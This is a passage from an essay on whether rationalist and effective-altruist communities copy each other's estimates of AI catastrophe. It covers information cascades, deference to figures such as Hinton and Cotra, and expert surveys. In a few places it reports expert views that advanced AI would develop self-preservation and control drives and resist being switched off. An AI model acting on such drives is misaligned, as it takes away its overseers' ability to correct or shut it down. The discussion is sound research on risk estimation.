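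Reassuring arguments can also be counted more than once. Someone who starts at 10% and hears a good reason to halve the odds should end at about 5%. If they hear that same reason from three colleagues in the same laboratory and count it each time, their estimate drops to 1.4%.

### Information cascades

People can avoid these mistakes, at least in principle, but even people who make no mistakes can end up agreeing on almost no evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a line of people who each choose in turn whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew.

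In an AI version of their model, researchers enter a field one at a time and publicly say whether they think the danger is real. Each starts out thinking the danger is as likely to be real as not, then privately finds evidence that points the right way 75% of the time.

1. Carla has only her own findings to go on. They are alarming, so she says the danger is real, and everyone can infer what she found.
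2. Dan agrees with her if his findings are also alarming. If they are reassuring, they cancel out Carla's, and he tosses a coin. In this case he ends up saying that the danger is real.
3. Ellen has reassuring findings. They cancel out Carla's, which leaves her with Dan's choice. Dan is more likely to have spoken as he did if the danger is real, so Ellen should think it about 58% likely. She sides with them, and she would obviously have done the same with alarming findings.
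4. Faisal sees three worried people. But Ellen would have said the same thing whatever she had found, so her choice tells him nothing. He is exactly where Ellen was and reasons as she did, and so does everybody after him.

An outsider who sees a thousand researchers agree in this way should be 81% confident that they are right. Seeing only Carla and Dan would justify the same confidence, and seeing only Carla would justify 75%. The whole line settles on the wrong answer about 19% of the time, although a thousand people who pooled their private findings would almost certainly get it right. Cascades also start quickly. Even when private findings are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that ten people decide without starting one is less than one in a thousand.

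Such a consensus breaks easily because it depends on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private findings can be enough to make people rely on their own information again. In their calculations for 1,000 people, an average of one public release of information raised the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten releases raised it to 98%. If a laboratory had come to dismiss the danger through a cascade, an event like the Hugging Face break-in might quickly overturn its consensus, and good news might overturn a consensus of alarm just as easily.

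How well the model fits p(doom) depends on what people can see. Signing a letter or joining a company is a yes-or-no act, like the choices in the model. A stated probability carries more information, and the 1992 paper notes another economist's result that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. The habit of swapping exact numbers, which may cause anchoring, could therefore also protect a group from cascades, though less so when people round everything to 5% or 10%. If everyone also explains their reasons, enough contrary findings will eventually change the group's mind. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed thirty years of this research and found that watching other people can either pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether.

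### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

If cascades start because people hide what they privately think, an obvious remedy is for them to report both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, which takes into account what others believe.

At a question-and-answer session in June 2024 at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that his estimate was 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. This adjustment divided his odds by at least four at the top of that range and at least nine at the bottom.

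Deference to others lowered Hinton's estimate a great deal, whereas critics of deference usually worry about newcomers who raise theirs to match alarmed friends. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that some people around him put the risk under 1%, and that LeCun, his friend and former postdoctoral researcher, thinks humans will always stay in control. Yudkowsky, he said, is confident that superintelligent machines would wipe everyone out. Hinton himself thought that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

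The two figures usually circulate separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the "more than 50 percent". Most news reports give only the 10% to 20%. Both quotations are accurate, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how worried Hinton is.

The lower figure has also barely changed. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview Hinton gave to the BBC that September, says that he once thought a catastrophe was possible in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. He called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and 1% a silly one. A month later he was still giving 10% to 20%, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a report on his interview with the *Guardian*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that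 the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he pointed out that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. A number chosen partly to convey seriousness may not reflect small changes in what Hinton believes, so its stability is weak evidence that his beliefs haven't changed.

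An all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account, is more useful for deciding whether to take a risk, because other people may have noticed something. Independent impressions are more useful for collecting opinions. Suppose three colleagues have independent impressions of 50%, 5% and 5%, and each then moves halfway to the group's average of 20%. They now report 35%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The average is still 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest has halved, and an outsider could mistake the smaller gap for three people converging on the truth. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% already includes some of LeCun's optimism, so averaging it with LeCun's own estimate counts LeCun's view more than once.

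One weakness of Hinton's adjustment is that his friendships and career determined whose opinions counted as those of "everybody I know." He would have reached a different estimate if he had spent his career at MIRI. The combined weight of his acquaintances' opinions also depends on how many separate judgments they contain.

An independent impression also depends partly on other people, because it sets aside their beliefs but not their arguments. Two researchers who have never met could each think hard about the same chapter of *Superintelligence*, report their own conclusions and repeat every mistake in the chapter. Only surveys of community members can show how often they form an independent impression or keep it separate from their final estimate.

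### The guru and the followers

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for a layperson choosing between disagreeing experts. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks whether such a person should side with the greater number. Goldman thought this could go badly wrong, and he imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Ten thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

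Goldman's proof uses the same odds as the three-listeners example. Once you know that the guru believes something, a follower's agreement should multiply your odds that it is true by the chance that the follower would agree if it were true, divided by the chance that they would agree if it were false. A blind follower would agree either way, so the factor is 1 and your odds stay the same. A follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 80% of the time, whether or not they are true, also adds nothing. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

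A follower's agreement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. If she would agree 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, her agreement doubles the odds that the guru is right. Goldman described two ways she could meet this condition. She might have reached the belief without the guru, for example through her own experiment, or she might have checked the guru's reasons for flaws the guru had missed and found none. In both cases she could have noticed an error. Goldman added that experts in the same field commonly depend on a third expert even when neither has influenced the other, so a layperson shouldn't assume that two specialists are independent just because they have never spoken.

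In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady replied that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general. He argued that Goldman's formal proof relied on an unjustified assumption and that the examples were less convincing than they looked. He used information cascades to identify what was right in Goldman's principle, and ended with a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of experts on each side.

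Jennifer Lackey took the objection further in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* tests her reply with an example of a logic exam, in which Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad both have the other, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey's point is that the story leaves out how Chad copied. He may have copied without thinking, but he may also have checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. If he did, he depended on Beth and still gave an onlooker some additional reason to trust her answer. Lackey called this autonomous dependence.

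Goldman and Lackey disagree less than they first appear to. Lackey's careful copier resembles Goldman's follower who checks the guru's reasons, and both count because they might have refused to agree. The two philosophers disagree mostly about people who check only the source. On Lackey's view, a machine learning student who knows nothing about instrumental convergence, but has good grounds for thinking Hinton careful, could still add a little weight by choosing to trust him.

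Barnett proposes a test that handles these cases. An agreeing opinion adds no support if you could have predicted it with certainty. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, Beth's answer alone justifies about 83% confidence. Chad's agreement raises that to 96% if he worked independently, and leaves it at 83% if he was bound to copy her. If their strengths differ so much that they rarely make the same mistake, their agreement justifies even more confidence than agreement between independent judges.

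The test also detects dependence when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by how the chickens strut, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. Dawn uses head movements, which are equally reliable. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker has no reason to prefer either answer, provided nobody can misapply the method. This holds even if the millions have never met and each discovered the strut method alone. People who separately work through the four-step argument for AI catastrophe are in a similar position. They count as fewer judges than their number suggests, but as more than one, because an argument about AI is much easier to misapply or reject than a rule about chickens.

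Agreement among people who heard the same argument is stronger evidence when they could easily have rejected it. Suppose careful listeners accept a good argument 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Each listener who accepts it triples the odds that the argument is good, and each who rejects it halves them. If a speaker is so charming that 60% of listeners accept any argument, their acceptance is no evidence that the argument is good. An outsider also needs to know how many people rejected the argument, and they are harder to find because they rarely write about it.

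Winning more converts also can't make an argument stronger than it is. If a good argument should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 5, a thousand thoughtful converts could at most make a listener sure that the argument is good, which would raise the listener's estimate from 1% to about 5%. So when three people accept an argument, a listener may have reason to trust it more, but should still apply it only once.

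Influence can improve a group's judgment. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) examines a purported proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide for themselves. The proof assumes that when experts influence each other, all the extra agreement is on falsehoods, but influence also makes them agree more often on truths. In Wright's example, Iris and Jill can each rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, but not enough of them until they talk. Wright still values experts who think for themselves, because they expose a hypothesis to a wider range of criticism, but only if they bring different knowledge to it. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. On this view, a community that argues constantly could be more accurate than a set of isolated researchers, even though the number of its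 members who agree would be weaker evidence.

### Shared error and shared evidence

Estimates that count as one can still be correct. A hundred clocks set by the same radio signal give no more information than one clock, but all of them are right if the signal is accurate. If the signal is an hour off, they agree just as closely. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a study of how to pool experts' opinions, deals with opinions that are dependent because the experts have information in common, and that shared information may be excellent.

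Practitioners' estimates of catastrophe could be similar because they share a sound argument or because they share a mistake. Suppose three researchers all start at 1%, read the same argument and move to 5%. If the argument justifies that increase, they are right to move. If it has a flaw that none of them saw and deserves no weight, all three should have stayed at 1%. They report 5% either way, so an outsider cannot tell from their agreement whether the argument is sound. The outsider would have to examine the argument or find evidence about how each researcher arrived at the figure.

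## Do people in the communities take their estimates from each other?

Many people in these communities take their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive from each other, and a few have described doing so. There is less evidence about whether they do the same with estimates of catastrophe.

Clarke (2022) wrote on the EA Forum, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, but that few who answered had worked out their own view. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's dates as independent evidence when all their information came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If that guess was roughly right, people who heard the same date from thirty acquaintances would become far too sure of it, and friends who talked mostly to each other would drift towards the same date without good reason. Clarke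 thought conversations about p(doom) probably had the same problem.

Evan Gaensbauer once tried to trace a belief about AI to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain threshold, which Gaensbauer no longer remembered. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those smart people had heard it from other smart people, and Gaensbauer eventually traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so the dozen people were all repeating one person's opinion. Hassabis was proved right about a year later, but almost none of the people who had believed the claim could explain it.

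Another reader pointed out that people can defer without noticing. If someone you admire says that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons, you may think you are weighing the reasons when you are using them as an excuse to adopt the date. Clarke admitted to doing this often.

### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke also helped run a survey that month. It was open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong responded. They named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could name themselves to show that they relied on their independent impression.

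Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The results hardly changed when the organisers gave more points to first choices than to second and third ones.

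The organisers thought that some of these people had highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions, so they also counted them in groups. They put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in an Open Philanthropy group and Yudkowsky in a MIRI group, and left Kokotajlo by himself, which reduced the five leading names to three sources. The Open Philanthropy group must have been well ahead, because Cotra alone had at least twice as many mentions as either Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo. The people respondents trusted on the future of AI mostly belonged to their own communities, and respondents gave the surveys of AI researchers by Grace's team less weight than one commenter had expected.

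The survey probably made respondents look more independent than they were. One commenter suggested that people with their own view were keener to answer because having one is cool. Another agreed, and added that some people may not have wanted to admit, even to themselves, that they had none. A LessWrong reader who had filled in the form couldn't remember their answer, but thought they had probably chosen "inside view", the communities' usual phrase for an independent impression. They wrote that they had really had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had influenced them heavily, although they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

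The survey's 91 respondents were volunteers and may not resemble the communities as a whole. The organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person, or how much thought makes an impression independent. The organisers also didn't ask about p(doom), and nobody seems to have repeated the survey with that question.

### The report behind the dates

Cotra owed her position to one report, which Open Philanthropy asked her to write to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She posted a draft in September 2020. It was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

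1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computing capacity of a human brain, and another was all the computation that animals' brains had done in the course of evolution. She combined them in a weighted average and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, kept back 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.
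2. She estimated how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing, through bigger budgets, cheaper chips and algorithms that got more out of each calculation.
3. She worked out when the supply would reach the requirement.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her draft had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. These figures were close to her overall view at the time, though her own probabilities had varied a good deal. When she released the draft, she warned that the estimates were still "very much in flux".

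Several of the other people respondents named had also used the report. Karnofsky summarised it in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called it the forecast he found most informative. Kokotajlo praised the model and, according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, said he had based *AI 2027* on it after replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates. An EA Forum essay, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, listed people who deferred to the report for their timelines among the readers it might help.

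The report contained an error that everyone who relied on it would have shared. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. She had been nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from one study of image-recognition software, which she checked against Christiano's summary of an older study by Katja Grace. Someone who consulted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in 2021 and found them in broad agreement might not have realised how much the three had relied on each other.

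Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Because growth compounds, this was a large mistake. A developer who needs a million times more computation would wait about eleven years at the lower rate and six at the higher one. A later version of the model, which uses the measured figures, points to AGI around 2030. The communities' most influential shared source made them less alarmed than the evidence now warrants.

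Some insiders privately expected AI sooner than the report forecast. William MacAskill recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's. Another person remembered a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, both close to the organisation, took short timelines seriously. The hosts insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. Outsiders who deferred to the published date couldn't see these opinions, and hidden opinions allow an information cascade to start.

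People can change their p(doom) by adopting someone else's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, even if their view of how dangerous it is stays the same. Suppose someone thinks that transformative AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they adopt Cotra's 15% chance that it arrives by 2036, they get a 3% risk by that year. If they adopt someone else's 60%, they get 12%. An estimate with no time limit would change less, though people who expect AI soon also tend to think it more dangerous.

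### Deference about the danger itself

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, and that a fair number were more frightened than they needed to be. His main evidence was the response to "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel thought the post offered no substantial new arguments, yet it caused a great stir, and he couldn't imagine that happening if someone else had written it. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people beyond the effect of his arguments. That seems likely, but a post can upset readers without changing their estimates, and Garfinkel had no estimates from before and after the post to compare.

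He also listed predictions that Yudkowsky had got wrong, and acknowledged cherry-picking them. One critic agreed that many people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky but objected to judging him this way. The critic argued that scoring past predictions rewards people who report all-things-considered views and penalises those who report independent impressions, so readers who followed the scores would end up deferring to people who were deferring to others.

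In December 2025, Yudkowsky made the reverse complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in about thirty years and put the chance of ruin below 10%, and that these beliefs had determined how it spent its money. He thought its staff had let their funders and friends influence their views. A safety researcher who had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that the two figures were about right for 2020, but remembered asking someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion and getting no answer, because the organisation didn't want the people it funded to adapt their views to its own.

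The same researcher thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, and that rationalists had deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky, because each had a reputation for good thinking. "Both groups tend to underestimate how much deference they are doing," the researcher wrote. This is one person's impression, but the researcher had dealt with both groups and had reasons to respect each.

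### Shared offices, houses and a holiday

People who live and work together have many chances to pick up each other's estimates. The publication Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people whom its existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. In 2023 the academic David Krueger reported that researchers outside universities had told him they avoided ordinary academic publication partly because they were already working with everybody they wanted to talk to.

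The communities also have a campus in Berkeley, Lighthaven. Its main building, Aumann Hall, has seven bedrooms and common areas for parties and weekend conferences, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a *New York Times* report. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist who has studied both movements, says in the report that they built a well-funded ecosystem to spread and validate their ideology.

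The hall is named after the game theorist Robert Aumann, whose work suggests another reason why rationalists might converge. In 1976 he proved that two rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. So a rationalist who moves towards a friend's p(doom) may regard it as good reasoning. But the proof takes the shared prior as given, and critics suspect that the communities' prior is mistaken.

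The largest event in the community's year is the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches that Raymond Arnold started in a New York apartment in 2011. Royster reported on the Berkeley gathering of 6 December 2025 for Religion News Service in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*. Nearly 500 people came, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI. The lights dimmed as the programme grew more sombre, and at the darkest point Arnold told the audience he didn't think humanity was going to make it. The songs then became more defiant and the lights came up again.

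A Solstice evening like this could plausibly change what people believe, and Arnold worried about that. Beforehand, he wrote in *Future Proofing Solstice* that his own p(doom) had passed 50%, but that people in the community disagreed a lot. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) he guessed that fewer than a quarter of those present shared his pessimism. He thought it wrong for organisers to use a ritual to shape people's beliefs, and had tried out the programme at three rehearsals on people he expected to dislike it.

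Attendees' reactions varied. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and has helped run the event for years, told Royster that she was less pessimistic than Arnold but found his view plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Little Echo* that he agreed with Arnold about the odds, yet had felt during the evening that humanity would win. One person went home angry and sad. Arnold had wanted a speaker who had chosen not to work on existential risk, but the people he approached dropped out because the mood of the event didn't suit them, so the audience heard a narrower range of opinion than the community held. Nobody seems to have asked the audience for a p(doom) before and after the event, as the organisers of the Harvard event did.

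People can live among rationalists without sharing their worldview. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger (2024) described going to an earlier Solstice as a Christian who attended church every week, lived in a rationalist group house and worked in an AI safety office. He went because about five people had told him they particularly wanted his opinion. One reader of the essay replied that rejecting religious faith was an unofficial test for full membership of the community.

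### How closed the research field is

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure insularity from published papers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or with AI ethics (the study of present harms such as bias), and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers chose collaborators from their own field 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers did so 68.2% of the time, so safety is only slightly more closed than ethics, the field that criticises it.

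Some of the other results look weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

The study provides little evidence about p(doom). It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the communities do much of their arguing, and it doesn't record who is a rationalist or an effective altruist. Two people can also write a paper together on how users trick chatbots into misbehaving and disagree completely about the risk of extinction.

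The field has also grown so fast that its original members no longer make up most of it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to 1,290. Silva still calls the field insular, relying on the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. That description probably fits the older core in Berkeley and London better than the many newcomers, most of whom could publish a safety paper without any contact with rationalists.

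Closeness matters less if people check each other's work, but there is some evidence that they rarely do. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined a sample of alignment papers and found no independent verification in any of them. A widely cited result may therefore rest on one team's experiment, though few papers in any fast-moving field would have been independently verified by the time they were published.

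### Disagreement inside the communities

Members' estimates range from about 1% to above 95%, too wide a spread for everyone to have copied a common number in a single cascade. Bates arrived at 1.6%, and Yudkowsky thinks disaster almost certain. In Bensinger's survey, one respondent answered both questions with about 2%, while the five people from MIRI gave a mean of 80% on the second question. Several smaller cascades could have produced this spread, with one group settling on a high number and another on a low one. The gap between MIRI and everybody else fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that people who find Yudkowsky's arguments convincing go to work for him.

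Leading figures criticise each other's estimates in public. Yudkowsky accused Joe Carlsmith of reaching his estimate of about 5% through the fallacy of dividing an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities until the answer is too small. Another participant in that discussion had thought Carlsmith's figure silly when it came out, and believed that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI grants had also put the risk higher. If so, most of them didn't defer even to their own organisation's report.

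In an exercise Toby Ord ran in 2017, he and seven colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of how likely they thought AGI was by each date, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The range was 55 years, but five of the eight dates were between 2032 and 2035. The participants worked at the same institute and had presumably discussed the subject many times, so earlier conversations could explain the cluster just as well as shared evidence could.

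People in these communities also try to limit copying by stating their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe without deferring to others. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post, gave figures close to their independent impression "to avoid deference cascades". They also found it hard to separate that impression from deference, because their views came from talking to many different people. Stating independent impressions makes copying easier to detect, but someone who has absorbed a friend's assumptions will sincerely report them as their own.

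Social pressure has sometimes pushed estimates down. One EA Forum commenter recalled answering an August 2020 survey of safety and strategy researchers and giving a probability of 65% to things that they expected many reputable effective altruists to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers because they believed the survey was anonymous, but felt uneasy about making themselves or the community look weird. They had also noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon when talking to people whom high ones might put off. Bensinger suggested that people do this because calling a strange risk likely makes them sound like cranks, while calling it unlikely but worth worrying about makes them sound like sober scientists. This pressure has probably weakened since 2023, when eminent scientists began to give high numbers on television.

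### How correlated the errors might be

Clarke's worry matters because shared errors make a group's estimates weaker evidence. Nobody can measure how correlated members' errors on p(doom) are while the right answer is unknown. The spread of estimates doesn't show this either, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the estimates together.

As a rough calculation, suppose the typical member says 25%, or odds of 1:3, and about two-thirds of members give odds within a factor of five of that, from about 6% to 63%. These figures are broadly in line with surveys of people who work on the risk. Given this spread, the correlation between members' errors depends on how far off the group's typical answer tends to be. That correlation limits how many independent judges even a very large group is equivalent to.

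| How far off the group's typical odds tend to be | Right answer, if the group says 25% | Correlation of errors | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 14% or 40% | 0.16 | 6.4 judges |
| A factor of 5 | 6% or 63% | 0.50 | 2 judges |
| A factor of 10 | 3% or 77% | 0.67 | 1.5 judges |

A factor between two and five seems most plausible. Members learned the same few arguments, many took their dates from the same report, and they trust a short list of people. They also tend to ignore the same people. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of dismissing sceptics such as Gary Marcus and whole academic fields. However, members disagree widely over risk and freely criticise their leaders, which suggests some independence. On these assumptions, the 59 guests at the 2026 summit would be equivalent to between two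 and six independent judges.

Estimating how many independent judges the communities amount to requires an opinion on how wrong they could be. Someone who thinks the whole argument for catastrophe is confused would say they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and would conclude that they amount to little more than one judge. Someone who finds the argument sound would choose a small factor and count more judges. The number of independent judges therefore can't settle the dispute over the argument.

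Researchers could at least measure how much people copy each other's estimates. In another comment on Clarke's post, Aaron Mai suggested asking effective altruists for their probability of some claim, showing them someone else's, asking again, and comparing the change with how a rational person would respond under a formal model. Varying whether the other person was an expert in the field, an expert in something else or a layperson would show whose opinions people follow and how closely. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. To test whether copying also leads people to make the same errors, researchers would need questions that are settled within a year or two, such as how well the next AI model will do on a given test. They would then have to assume that people err about extinction in much the same way as they do on those questions.

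## Do the communities create worry, or attract worried people?

Rationalists and effective altruists give higher estimates of catastrophe than most AI researchers, but that doesn't show that the communities raised anyone's estimate. People may become more worried by spending time in them, because they hear the arguments for danger there and their friends take those arguments seriously. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may seek the communities out. Some trait may also lead people both to worry and to join. For example, someone who enjoys following a long chain of abstract reasoning to a strange conclusion might like both *Superintelligence* and LessWrong, and would have worried after reading the book even if the website had never existed.

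Selection alone can produce a very worried group. Suppose a university has 1,000 computer science students, of whom 100 put the chance of AI catastrophe above 10%. Later, 30 of those 100 join AI safety teams, as do 9 of the other 900. A survey of these 39 recruits would find that 77% give high estimates, compared with 10% of the students they came from, although nobody changed their mind. Most of the worried students, 70 out of 100, never joined a team.

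Comparing people's estimates from before and after they joined would help separate these explanations, but hardly anyone recorded them, so the evidence is indirect. Many LessWrong readers came for a Harry Potter novel, and many early effective altruists came to fight poverty. Worry about AI can't have drawn them in, so if they worry now, either the communities persuaded them or they were the kind of people who would have become worried anyway. People apply to AI safety teams, by contrast, because they are worried. The communities may therefore have created much of the worry among their own members, while the teams mostly recruited people who were already worried.

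Some insiders think the communities persuaded people by means other than open argument. Nuño Sempere attended a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops for rationalists, organised until 2019. He wrote in a 2023 essay that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong. He also thought it telling that people who move to the Bay Area tend to raise their estimates. The essay quotes a co-founder who had left CFAR and who alleged that its workshops had a mostly hidden aim of frightening people about AI and perhaps recruiting them for MIRI.

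A MIRI employee who had attended two of the workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest, but found it depressingly realistic that such a project could go wrong in the way alleged. On the Bay Area, the employee argued that the pressure outside the communities is stronger and pushes people to dismiss the risk, because the idea of machines killing everyone sounds absurd and people need time and company before they can consider it seriously. All these accounts come from participants with strong feelings. Moving to the Bay Area also often means starting a job in AI, which could change someone's mind for better reasons than peer pressure.

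### Who knows the arguments

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the fullest study of how experts' worry relates to their knowledge of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and their agreement with nine statements about the dangers of AI.

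The answers formed two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. The second group expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they were more likely to work on safety.

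According to the abstract of Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, that 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts, though the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among experts who knew the concept at least fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people knew it that well, so the 12-point gap amounts to about three people. The gap was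 wider for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. On this view, engineers will naturally assume that an off switch solves the problem if they haven't come across the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

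A critic could argue that knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence" is partly a measure of contact with the communities, because people learn it mostly from books, forums and fellowships connected with them. People who can explain what a rising sign is presumably believe in astrology more than people who can't, but that doesn't mean astrology's sceptics need more education. People who can explain how vaccines work presumably also trust them more, and in that case the sceptics do need more education. The correlation between knowledge and belief would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one AI risk resembles.

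The survey contains some evidence that worry doesn't depend on knowing the vocabulary. 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, though most of them knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. They may have reached this view on their own or picked it up from films.

A taste for abstract argument could also explain some of the correlation. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with the machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. Field compares the divide to Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between researchers with an engineering approach, who reason from the faults of existing systems, and those with a philosophical approach, who are willing to reason from thought experiments about very advanced ones. A philosophically minded researcher might both read about instrumental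 convergence and worry about AI without the reading having caused the worry.

The sample makes it even harder to choose between these explanations. Only 9% of respondents, or eight to ten people, worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship also funded the survey, which Field ran while a fellow there. Safety researchers presumably know the terms and worry about the risk, so they could make up a third or more of the 23 people who knew instrumental convergence well. Much of the correlation might therefore come from the difference between the fellows and the other respondents.

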